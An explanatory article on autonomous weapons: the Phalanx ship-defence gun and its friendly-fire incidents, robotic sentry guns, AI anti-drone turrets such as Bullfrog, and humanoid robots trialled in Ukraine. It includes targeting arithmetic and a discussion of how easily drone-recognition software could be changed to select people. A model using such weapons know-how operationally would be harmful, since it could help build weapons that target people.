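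A search radar on the gun mount measures each object's direction, distance, height, speed and course. Using tests much like those in the ship's collision alarm, the software then checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship or could still turn to do so, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. An object 6 kilometres away and heading 3 degrees to one side of the ship would pass it at a distance of 6,000 × sin 3°, or about 310 metres. A missile could easily correct that, so the software keeps the object on the list, but it excludes a helicopter that is flying away.

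None of these tests establishes what the object is or who it belongs to. Many military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, but the Phalanx doesn't use this information. A friendly jet flying fast towards the ship can therefore pass every test.

If several objects pass, the software ranks them. The mount turns towards the most urgent one, and a second radar with a narrower, more precise view starts tracking it. The software predicts where the target will be when the shells arrive and aims there.

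The first shells may still miss because of wind, vibration or small measurement errors. The radar therefore tracks the outgoing shells as well as the target, and the software measures how far apart they pass. For small angles, the correction is:

change in aim (in radians) ≈ miss distance ÷ range

If the shells pass 3 metres to the left of a missile 1,000 metres away, the gun must turn 0.003 radians, or about 0.17 degrees, to the right. The software repeats this correction throughout the burst, without needing to identify the cause of the miss.

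The software must also determine when to stop firing, because the gun fires 75 rounds a second and its magazine holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds. Early versions fired continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, while later ones match burst length to the type of target, according to NavWeaps.

In an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea, because the software still treated it as a threat. Rounds hit the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

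### How much time a missile leaves

A missile flying at 300 metres per second and first detected 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, so it has the last 5 seconds to hit the missile.

The gun has to start firing a little earlier, because the shells also need time to get there. If they average 1,000 metres per second, they take 1.5 seconds to cover 1.5 kilometres. The time between detection and the first shot is then:

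time to decide = (6,000 − 1,500) ÷ missile speed − 1.5

This gives 13.5 seconds for the 300-metre-per-second missile and 3.5 seconds for one flying at 900 metres per second, which then spends less than two seconds within effective range. Turning the mount halfway round also takes up to about a second and a half.

An alert operator could probably approve a shot at a single slow missile in 13.5 seconds, so the timing doesn't prove that the gun must always fire without approval. The case for automatic firing is much stronger with a fast missile, or with several at once, when any delay over the first leaves less time for the second. The case for automation is strongest for aiming, because no person could measure the misses and correct the gun repeatedly within 5 seconds.

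### Control through settings

Because attacks leave so little time, people exercise most of their control over the gun beforehand. In standby, the gun does not fire. In another mode, the software recommends firing and an operator must approve it. In automatic mode, the gun fires when a target meets the criteria.

The crew can also limit the directions in which the gun may fire and adjust the speeds that count as threatening. Raising the minimum speed protects slow friendly helicopters but lets slow attack drones through. Blocking fire in the direction of a nearby ship protects that ship but leaves a gap in the defence, and the blocked sector has to change as the ships move.

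The most important decision is whether to activate the gun. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The frigate's Phalanx was on standby because the crew didn't expect an attack. Leaving a gun in automatic mode all the time would avoid that mistake but endanger every friendly aircraft that came near.

An operator watching a Phalanx in automatic mode can still order it to hold fire. This works best before the first shot, if the operator realises in time that the target is friendly. Once the gun is firing, it fires another 75 rounds for each second the operator hesitates, and the operator cannot recall them.

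Under the Pentagon's directive, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It is exempt from review by senior officials as long as it defends its ship and targets only equipment.

### The rounds that hit USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait. Its crew launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff.

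The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* cites an estimate by Missouri's former executive officer that four rounds hit the ship. Three bounced off, and the fourth went through thin metal and an empty guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. Missouri was well beyond the gun's effective range, but rounds that miss can travel about 5.5 kilometres.

Accounts differ on what prompted the chaff. The Department of Defense places the incident in the engagement in which a British ship, HMS Gloucester, shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later, after Gloucester had left, when another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably coming. If this is right, Missouri's crew was responding to a false alarm.

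The gun's software treated the chaff cloud as a target and fired without anyone ordering it to. The Department of Defense says that the gun "malfunctioned" but does not explain how. A fault is plausible, because chaff drifts with the wind and should fail a test for missile-like speed. But even a working gun would not have checked whether a friendly ship was behind its target.

People decided to put Jarrett's gun in automatic mode with Missouri nearby and to launch chaff that, according to The War Zone, fell between the two ships. Each decision made sense as a defence against missiles, but the combination was dangerous.

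### The A-6 shot down by Yūgiri

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx in the Pacific, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack jet, was towing a target past the ship. The gun hit the jet instead of the target. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yūgiri picked them up within minutes.

Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical failure. They said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that Japanese investigators concluded that October that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position. They also faulted the captain for not noticing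 the mistake.

The length of the tow cable determines how much that check would have helped. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that US officials put the target about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long.

The jet was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. If it passed directly over the ship, it would have flown 3 kilometres within the gun's effective range, which takes about 17 seconds. With a 4-kilometre cable, the target would have come into range about 6 seconds after the jet left, so waiting for confirmation would have given the gun a clear shot. With a 100-metre cable, the jet and the target would have been in range together for almost the whole pass. The 4-kilometre figure is more likely, since firing live rounds at a target 100 metres behind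 a crewed jet would be reckless.

The officer's early order allowed the gun to fire while the jet was still in danger, but it doesn't explain why the gun was aiming at the jet. The radar may have locked onto the jet from the start, or it may have found the target first and then followed the cable forward. Either way, the software had no test that could identify the jet as friendly. A person approved this shot, unlike the burst that hit Missouri, but without finding out where the jet was.

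### USS Gravely and the Strait of Hormuz

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down an anti-ship missile that Yemen's Houthi forces had fired into the Red Sea. A senior US defence official confirmed that the missile had come within a nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) of the ship (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday*). According to Tollast (2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*), such missiles fly at around 1,100 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds.

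US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. A missile at that distance would have needed more than 40 seconds to arrive. The official declined to tell Ziezulewicz why Gravely hadn't used its longer-range weapons. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, didn't say whether the missile was aimed at Gravely, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024).

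The interception shows that the gun can stop a real missile at about the distance its designers intended, but one success isn't enough to estimate its hit rate. It isn't publicly clear whether the gun fired automatically or an operator approved the shot.

US destroyers used the gun again in May 2026. CENTCOM (2026) reported that Iranian forces attacked USS Truxtun, USS Rafael Peralta and USS Mason with missiles, drones and small boats in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May. Officials told CBS News that the ships fired their five-inch guns and CIWS during several hours of fighting, and that swarms of fast boats came close enough for the ships to open fire on them.

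CBS doesn't specify what the Phalanx guns fired at. If they fired at the boats, their targets had people aboard. The current Phalanx has a camera and infrared sensor that can help an operator identify a boat before firing. These are more useful against boats than missiles because even a fast boat takes much longer to arrive. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second needs five minutes to cover 6 kilometres.

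### Target choice, information and time to intervene

In automatic mode, the software chooses the target using criteria people set before the attack. In the mode that requires approval, the software proposes a target and the operator decides whether to shoot.

When officers choose the mode, they can know which friendly ships and aircraft are nearby and how likely an attack is. The operator then has radar tracks and, on newer guns, a camera image. The camera could help prevent another accident like the one involving the Yūgiri, but only if somebody looks at the image before the gun fires.

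An operator has the same 13.5 seconds for the slower missile, or 3.5 seconds for the faster one, to stop the gun before it fires, and needs part of that time to find out that something is wrong.

### Why few states object at sea, and why land differs

Few states object to guns like the Phalanx. The Decoder's *AI in war* cites an estimate by the military analyst Paul Scharre that more than 30 countries use similar defensive systems, which attack by themselves under human supervision. These countries have an obvious interest in keeping the weapons legal, but there are also good reasons to accept them.

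The main reason is that the gun's targets are mostly objects, and its rules suit them well. Very few harmless things fly low and fast straight at a warship. The gun's short range also limits the area in which a mistake can do harm. An airliner cruising at 10 kilometres is far above its reach. The Patriot air-defence missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, covers far more airspace. The crew who switch on the gun are also the people most likely to die if it doesn't fire.

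Some of these reasons still apply on land when the target is a shell. The US Army sent a version of the Phalanx to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down mortar rounds and rockets. An incoming mortar round leaves little time to react and has nobody aboard, but bullets that miss it can fall on a town instead of into the sea. NavWeaps reports that the Army uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight to reduce the danger to civilians and friendly troops.

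The case is much weaker for a land gun that fires at people or vehicles. A farmer and a soldier can approach a base at the same speed and from the same direction, so rules based on movement can't distinguish them. The operator also usually has more time. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes more than six minutes to cover 600 metres, which is long enough to look at a camera image, call out a warning and wait for a response.

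## Sentry guns and anti-drone gun turrets

A robotic sentry gun is a turret that detects and tracks people and aims a machine gun at them. South Korea and Israel developed such guns in the 2000s to guard their borders, and in service an operator has normally decided whether to shoot. Newer turrets use learned image recognition to shoot at drones. The US military is buying these in small numbers, and Ukraine has tried them against Russian attack drones. Both kinds have much the same hardware, so it is mostly the software and the operators' orders that keep an anti-drone gun from shooting at people.

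### Guns that watch for people

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only three models of sentry gun. They resemble naval guns such as the Phalanx but fire smaller rounds, usually at people. SIPRI suggests that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name, because the software's main function is to keep watch without fatigue.

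| Gun | Maker | Can it fire without approval? | Where it has served |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Samsung Techwin, South Korea | Disputed | Trials at or near the Korean border, and in Iraq and Afghanistan; retired by 2017 |
| Super aEgis II | DODAAM, South Korea | Yes, in some modes | Reportedly at air bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |
| Sentry Tech | Rafael, Israel | Reportedly not | The border with Gaza |

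All three combine daylight and infrared cameras and recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that the SGR-A1's software can tell humans from animals and objects. The software probably relies more on hand-written rules than a modern classifier does, given its age.

The makers have advertised finer distinctions. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under a person's clothes. DODAAM was also working on software to tell friend from foe by the uniform. Even if that worked, it would identify only the uniform, which a soldier may still be wearing after they stop fighting.

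### Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the sentry gun can spot an approaching person up to two miles away by day or one mile at night, and can issue a spoken warning. If the person doesn't surrender, its machine gun can hit them from up to 800 metres. Sources disagree about whether a human has to give the order to fire.

Velez-Green thinks the gun can work with a human only on the loop. His earliest evidence is a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could also make it. This is weak evidence, because an engineer who had made autonomous firing impossible might have said the same. He also cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several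 news outlets, though some of these sources may have relied on one another.

Samsung Techwin denied that the gun could fire on its own. In 2007 the company said that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots "cannot automatically fire". Human Rights Watch (2012) also says the gun fires if a human grants the command. This is useful evidence because the organisation opposes autonomous weapons and had good reason to point out an autonomous mode. SIPRI likewise reports that the gun only alerts its operators, and that there must be at least two of them, including a commander.

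Velez-Green replies that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an autonomous mode, given the bad publicity. This is a reason to give the denials little weight, but it isn't evidence that the mode exists.

The guns that soldiers used probably needed a human order to fire, but it is less certain whether the hardware could fire without one. A remotely operated gun fires when it receives an electrical command, and a program can send that command as easily as a person can, unless the key physically breaks the circuit. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reports experts' suggestion that an operator could alter the robot to make the decision itself. The dispute is about how well Samsung designed the lock, and public accounts don't describe it in enough detail to settle the matter.

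### Where the guns stood in Korea

Sources also disagree on whether the SGR-A1 was ever deployed in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land between North and South Korea. Gizmodo's *South Korea's DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* reports that a $330,000 unit was on trial there in 2010, with a remote command centre controlling its weapons. Velez-Green writes that several were reportedly operational by 2015. SIPRI says neither South Korean gun was ever deployed in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there.

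SIPRI's reason is weak, because the armistice had evidently not kept remotely fired guns out of the DMZ. In May 2020, as Yang reported, North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post inside the zone, and soldiers there tried to respond with a remotely fired K-6 heavy machine gun. SIPRI may still be right about the SGR-A1 if the trial unit stood on the zone's southern edge, which a reporter could easily describe as "in the DMZ". The evidence supports a trial at or near the zone in 2010, but not a permanent deployment. According to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), an earlier year-long trial of sensors and armed robots ended in 2007 with the plan on hold because the sensors were too unreliable.

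The 2020 incident also shows that the decision to fire may account for little of a delay. The bullets struck at about 7:41 in the morning, and the battalion commander ordered return fire at 7:56. The crew tried the remote gun from 8:01 to 8:04, but its firing pin had broken, which would also have prevented software from firing it without approval. Soldiers then moved another machine gun into place and fired it at 8:13, 32 minutes after the first impact.

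### The case for automatic fire in an empty zone

Velez-Green argues that automatic sentry guns would deter an invasion. An operator watching several guns could fall behind if attackers came in waves, and a sniper could escape while the gun waited for an order. He also argues that the DMZ is a controlled environment without civilians, so an army can reasonably presume that anyone within range is a combatant. He says Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the zone as an enemy.

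His point about waves of attackers depends on how many guns each operator controls. Someone running at 4 metres per second needs 200 seconds to cover 800 metres. An operator with ten guns, each with one runner in view, has 20 seconds for each runner. That is tight, but a second operator would double it to 40 seconds. The sniper is a better example, since even an operator with only one gun may be too slow.

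The presumption that everyone in the zone is an enemy is harder to defend. Bahk (2026) reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* that a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers during an operation in the DMZ on 21 September 2026. A gun that worked on this presumption would have classed those soldiers as enemies too. Refugees also sometimes cross the zone, although Velez-Green is right that most travel through China. He accepts that an operator might not be able to switch off a malfunctioning gun until it had shot its first victims.

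The mine led South Korea's army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, to propose robots and drones for dangerous work in the zone. The authorities are still studying how to deploy them safely, partly because a machine could accidentally cross the line into the North.

### What buyers wanted from the Super aEgis II

The autonomy of the Super aEgis II is much less in doubt. DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step alone, including questioning and warning an intruder through a speaker. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company created three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. In the second, the gun acts by itself unless the operator overrides it, and in the third nobody supervises it in real time.

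DODAAM told the BBC in 2015 that all its customers used the first mode. It is encouraging that the restraint came from armies that would face the consequences of the gun's errors, but the mode is still a setting. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the gun's features. An inspector at an air base would have to check the gun's configuration to know which kind of weapon it was.

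### Israel's guns along Gaza

Israel began using the Sentry Tech gun turret on the Gaza border in 2007. When its cameras detect a person, it alerts an operator in a control room, who takes over the gun. The operator can watch the person on video, speak to them and listen to the reply before deciding whether to fire. SIPRI found no reports of a mode in which the gun fires without an operator.

Remotely operated guns need working cameras and communications. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, it used small drones to disable observation posts and remotely operated guns along the Gaza border fence. An autonomous gun could have kept firing without a link to the control room, but it would still have needed its cameras.

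### How a turret hits a drone

An anti-drone turret has to find a small object in the sky and decide whether it is a drone or a bird, when at long range either may be only a few pixels wide. Developers train a classifier on labelled pictures of both. The software can also compare successive frames, because a gull's outline changes as it flaps, while a quadcopter keeps its shape and can hover, which few birds can do.

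The software then predicts the drone's path with the same kind of loop as the ship's radar. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on this problem for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, using the difference between an aircraft's predicted and actual movement to improve the next prediction.

The gun has to aim at where the drone will be when the bullet arrives. If a drone crosses in front of the gun at 40 metres per second and the bullet needs half a second to reach it:

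distance to aim ahead = drone's speed × bullet's flight time = 40 × 0.5 = 20 metres

The bullet also falls about 1.2 metres in that half-second, so the gun must aim slightly above the target. It needs almost no sideways lead to hit a drone flying straight at it.

This assumes the drone keeps its course after the shot. If a gust or a turn accelerates it sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it will be about 0.6 metres from the predicted point after half a second, roughly the width of a small drone, and 2.5 metres away after a full second. Aiming errors in the mount matter less. Janes gives the American Bullfrog turret a pointing accuracy finer than one-sixtieth of a degree, which means an error of less than about 23 centimetres at 800 metres. A better mount would therefore do little to extend the gun's range.

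### Bullfrog

Allen Control Systems, a company in Austin, Texas, makes the Bullfrog gun turret. The best-known version aims an M240, a standard US machine gun, with a stated range of 800 metres and a rate of 850 rounds a minute. The company trained its recognition software on pictures of drones, according to Flaherty in *Shooting UAVs*. The turret can indicate before firing whether a shot will be on target.

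Flaherty gives a "detection error" of under 2% but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it meant that the software mistakes one bird in 50 for a drone, then on a morning with 500 birds and five drones, the operator would get about ten false alerts and five real ones. An operator with a good zoom camera could quickly dismiss a gull, but a turret firing by itself would shoot a burst into the sky at each false alert, and the bullets would fall back to the ground.

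In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog turret for its Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, an anti-drone system that is mounted on two small vehicles and relies heavily on electronic warfare, according to Sampson (2026) in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*. The first prototype contract is worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). The Army had earlier awarded a $1.5 million contract to fit the turret to at least two combat vehicles for testing, Roaten reports in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*. In January 2026 the Army added a research contract worth up to about $2 million, according to HigherGov. Allen Control Systems (2026) announced that Bullfrog won an Army technology competition in February. Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret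 for maritime platforms* (2025) reports that US Special Operations Command has ordered the turret for boats.

Sampson writes that the Army and Navy already use the Bullfrog. Roaten (2026), in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, attributes this claim to the company. The Army contracts are for tests and research, so units may have the turret without it being in regular service yet.

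The main published result also comes from the company. Defense and Munitions reports that Bullfrog shot down all seven drones that came within range during Project Convergence, an Army exercise. That is a good result, but a turret that stops only 65% of drones would still stop all seven about one time in 20. The count also excludes any drones that stayed out of range. More than 40 soldiers qualified on the turret in under 30 minutes each, which shows that it is easy to operate but left them little time to learn when its recognition fails.

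The appeal of gun turrets is their low cost per kill. Sampson contrasts Iranian Shahed drones at around $35,000 with interceptor missiles at around $4 million, and the company advertises a cost per kill "as low as $10". If a round costs about a dollar, $10 buys ten rounds, or less than a second of fire. The company's figure leaves out the cost of the turret. A gun with a range of 800 metres also protects only about 2 square kilometres, so defending a city would take a great many turrets.

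Accounts differ on whether a human or the software fires Bullfrog, as they do for the SGR-A1. Mathews (2025) describes software that aims so that a human can shoot, and TechSpot reports that the company says an operator must order each engagement. Janes calls the system fully autonomous with a human on the loop. Flaherty writes that it has carried out the whole sequence autonomously in demonstrations. These accounts could all be accurate if the turret can fire by itself but its users choose to require approval.

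### Sky Sentinel, rifle sights and armed robots

Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a turret with a heavy machine gun, built mainly to shoot down Shahed drones. In 2025 its backers put the price at about $150,000 and said a prototype had already shot down several Shaheds. They did not say how many attempts it had made, so its success rate is unclear. They also said it needed very little human involvement, which leaves unclear whether an operator approves each burst.

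The SMASH sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter puts a similar aiming computer on a soldier's rifle. The soldier picks a target through the sight and squeezes the trigger. The sight calculates where to aim and holds the shot until the rifle is pointing there, a moment the soldier could easily miss. This is a semi-autonomous weapon because the soldier selects the target and the software times the shot. The British and US armies have bought these sights to shoot at drones.

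Militaries are also mounting turrets on uncrewed vehicles. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Army has tested an anti-drone shotgun turret on a driverless pickup truck. In Ukraine, small tracked and wheeled robots carry machine guns for use against infantry. On some, such as the Droid TW from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, software helps find and follow a target, while a soldier at a remote screen decides whether to fire. One of these robots held a front-line position for about six weeks in 2025, returning regularly for maintenance.

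### Turning an anti-drone gun on people

Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* points out that older defensive weapons often had fixed "target profiles" that limited what they would attack. Many people are comfortable with an automatic gun that shoots only at missiles or drones, but Bullfrog's M240 is an infantry machine gun, and nothing about the barrel or the mount restricts it to drones. TechSpot reports that company footage shows Bullfrog switching from aerial targets to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against selecting people. The footage shows that the gun can point low enough to aim at ground targets, but it is only weak evidence that the protection is missing, since a video would not necessarily show it.

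Adapting an anti-drone turret to target people needn't take much engineering. A classifier trained only on drones will not label a person, but developers can add that label, and pictures of people are far easier to collect than pictures of military drones. An operator who draws a box around a target may not need a label, since a simple tracker follows whatever is inside the box. The U.S. Army's *Magic Bullets* calls it "trivial" to make an automated system that detects, tracks and shoots a human.

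A mechanical stop that kept the barrel above the horizon would be a firmer limit than a list of labels, but it would also interfere with shooting down low-flying drones. A drone 20 metres up and 400 metres away is only about 3 degrees above the horizon, where a person on a low hill could also be. An army would have to remove the stop or accept a gap in its defence against such drones.

Smart Shooter's business shows that it is a short step from aiming turrets at drones to aiming them at people. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted one of the company's remotely operated turrets above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, to test it for crowd control. The army said it would fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped rounds, not live ammunition. Allen Control Systems has agreed to supply Bullfrog turrets to South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, Sengupta reports in *Allen Control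 Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*. Both countries have experience with sentry guns, though that doesn't mean they plan to use these turrets on people.

Allen Control Systems responds that Bullfrog is a counter-drone weapon and that a human must give the command to fire. If so, a person still chooses whom the turret shoots, as with any machine gun, and better aim might even reduce stray bullets. TechSpot objects that the button press means little when software has already selected, tracked and recommended the target. This overstates the problem, because an operator with a clear picture and enough time can refuse and stop the gun from firing.

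The company's answer is weak because the approval step may itself be a setting. Someone who can add people to the list of targets may also be able to switch off the request for approval, and each change looks small by itself. Under the Pentagon's rules, an operator-supervised turret that defends a base against drones is exempt from review by senior officials, but the same turret would need that review if it selected people. A legal limit based on target type, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would also depend on how each gun is configured, so it would need a way to check the settings initially and after every software update.

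### The operator's part in each shot

As armies have used the border guns, software detects a person and an operator decides whether that person is a target. Bullfrog's software proposes a drone as a target and, according to the maker, the operator orders the shot. A soldier with a SMASH sight selects the target directly. If Bullfrog or the Super aEgis II fires without an operator's approval, the software selects the target.

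The Sentry Tech operator can question the target and hear the answer, which is unusually good information for someone using a remote weapon. An anti-drone operator has a camera picture and the software's classification of the object as a drone. That is usually enough to rule out a bird, but it may not show whether the drone is friendly.

A drone flying at 40 metres per second crosses the Bullfrog turret's 800-metre range in 20 seconds, and if several arrive together, the turret has only a few seconds for each. This shortage of time is the main justification for automatic fire against drones, and it mostly does not apply when the target is a person on foot.

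## Humanoid robots in military trials

A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions, so in principle it can go where soldiers go and use their equipment. The main military example is the Phantom MK-1 from Foundation Future Industries, a start-up in San Francisco. The robot has been shown with guns, and two MK-1s went to Ukraine in 2026 for trials in scouting and carrying supplies. No public report describes a humanoid robot firing at an enemy.

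### What the MK-1 did in Ukraine

Foundation handed over the two robots in February 2026, initially to support reconnaissance at the front, according to a Time magazine report cited in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026). In April, Semafor reported that tests had begun and that the robots could inspect and transport weapons, but that front-line deployment was still planned. *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem* (Dellinger, 2026) summarises a CNBC account of the robots picking up supplies in potentially dangerous areas.

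InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes the work in Ukraine's humanoid robot trials as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions* makes the trials sound more like fighting than they were.

Neither Foundation nor Ukraine appears to have published how many trips the robots made, what loads they carried or how often they fell. The best clue to how they performed is the list of faults Foundation set out to fix in the next model, the MK2. According to InternetUA, the trials showed that a robot in the field must be able to get up after a fall and needs stronger joints and longer endurance. The MK-1 also had poor protection against water and dust and couldn't carry heavy loads.

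It isn't clear how much of the time a person was steering the robot. In November 2025 the company said that people would operate it and decide whether to fire, while AI handled path tracking, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025). The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* describes the robot as operating partly on its own and partly under supervised remote control. Most likely a person chose its tasks in Ukraine and software controlled its walking, but no public account confirms this.

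### Guns, contracts and a thousand robots

*Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), The Independent (Uganda)'s reprint of Time's article, describes the MK-1 appearing before Time's reporter in late February 2026 with a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle. Levytska summarises this as a robot that "can operate a variety of small arms", but holding a replica rifle is no evidence that the robot can aim and fire a real one. ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) includes a photograph labelled as an MK-1 loading a mortar, but it can't show whether the robot did so unaided.

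Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, told Wired in July that the company would unveil something related to arming its robots within a couple of months. That month, Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reported that the robots could use weapons from 2027. InternetUA reports that when Foundation presented the MK2 in November, its defence work still focused on logistics, and that it might build an armed version if the US military asked.

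The company's military contracts are modest. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) cites federal contracting data, reviewed by NBC Bay Area, that showed at least $18 million in deals with the Army, Air Force and Navy for research, logistics and equipment manufacturing. Semafor later reported a single $24 million Pentagon deal, but that figure is probably the total of several contracts. Contracting data matter more than usual because the president's son Eric Trump has invested in the company and advises it.

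The largest figure, up to 1,000 humanoids for Israel, has much less evidence behind it. *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* (Even Chen, 2026) reported on 12 November that Foundation said it was in talks to supply them, but Israel had not confirmed this. A day later, *Could Robots Replace Soldiers in Gaza?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the company denied any official negotiations and called the discussions exploratory, though its co-founder had described contacts with Israeli military officials.

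At the listed price of $100,000 each, a thousand MK-1 robots would cost $100 million, nearly five times what The Next Web says Foundation had raised. The company had also set a target of 10,000 robots in 2026, up from 40 the year before. But it was late paying wages that October and plans to begin early production of the MK2 in 2027.

### Why the robot has to balance itself

A standing humanoid is an upside-down pendulum. Once it starts to topple, gravity makes it topple faster. If its weight is centred one metre above the ground, the speed of the fall depends on this time:

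√(height ÷ gravity) = √(1 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.32 seconds

Once a humanoid robot is falling, its lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. If the operator's video arrives half a second late, the lean will have grown nearly fivefold by the time the operator sees it, so software on the robot has to keep it upright.

The usual way to stop a fall is to step in its direction. The foot has to land roughly this far beyond the point under the robot's centre:

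distance = speed of the body × 0.32 seconds

If a shove sends a humanoid robot's body sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the robot must put its foot about 16 centimetres out to that side. Engineers used to write such rules by hand. Many now train the robot by reinforcement learning in a simulator that varies the slopes, grip and shoves. They reward it for keeping to a set speed and penalise it for falling. The resulting policy commands the joints many times a second, but it may still fail on unfamiliar ground, such as deep mud over loose bricks.

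The MK-1 senses its surroundings mostly with cameras instead of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software must estimate distances from the pictures, build a map and plan a path around obstacles. This gets harder in smoke or darkness. A learned recogniser can label a door, a crate or a person, but it has the same weaknesses as the recognisers on drones.

According to Népszava, Foundation also uses "world models", which learn from video and simulation to build their own scenes of situations and objects. Humanoid.Guide's *Phantom MK1*, a catalogue entry marked as not verified, adds that a large language model helps turn a task into movements. It would break an instruction such as "bring the crate" into smaller actions. If the model misunderstands the instruction, the robot may go to the wrong crate even if it walks without error.

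| Function | Usual method | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and walking | Increasingly learned in simulation | Good on firm ground, less reliable on rubble or mud |
| Mapping and avoiding obstacles | Rules combined with learned vision | Good in well-lit buildings |
| Recognising objects | Learned | Good for familiar objects in clear view |
| Handling objects | Learned from demonstrations, or remote control | Reliable mainly for rehearsed tasks |
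| Deciding what the mission requires | A person | Software can plan simple errands |

### Walking, batteries and hands

Miller (2025) reports in *Ultimate Warrior?*, a Newsweek article, that the MK-1 can walk at nearly 4 miles per hour. This fits the catalogue's top speed of 1.7 metres per second, a brisk human walk. Miller also saw a private demonstration, which showed that the robot still needed improvement.

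A public race is better evidence of a humanoid's endurance than company claims. At Beijing's half marathon for humanoids in April 2025, 21 robots started and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes, so each battery lasted around 40 minutes. Humanoids have improved since then, but on patrol they would have no support crew following with spare batteries.

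Hands are harder to assess. The American maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory. That is impressive, but the parts came in a few known shapes and always went to the same place. Foundation says that its new control system, Cortex II, may need only 60 human demonstrations to learn an operation. A buyer would also want to know how often the system succeeds after learning it. If fetching a crate takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

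### Legs against wheels

A humanoid robot could use doors, stairs, ladders, driving seats and hand tools as they are, because they were built to fit people. An army could also give the same robot a different job each day. In an interview with Koetsier in *Terminator?*, Pathak gives examples ranging from logistics to being the "first body in" when troops break into a building. Going in first is dangerous, so a robot that can open inside doors and climb stairs would be useful.

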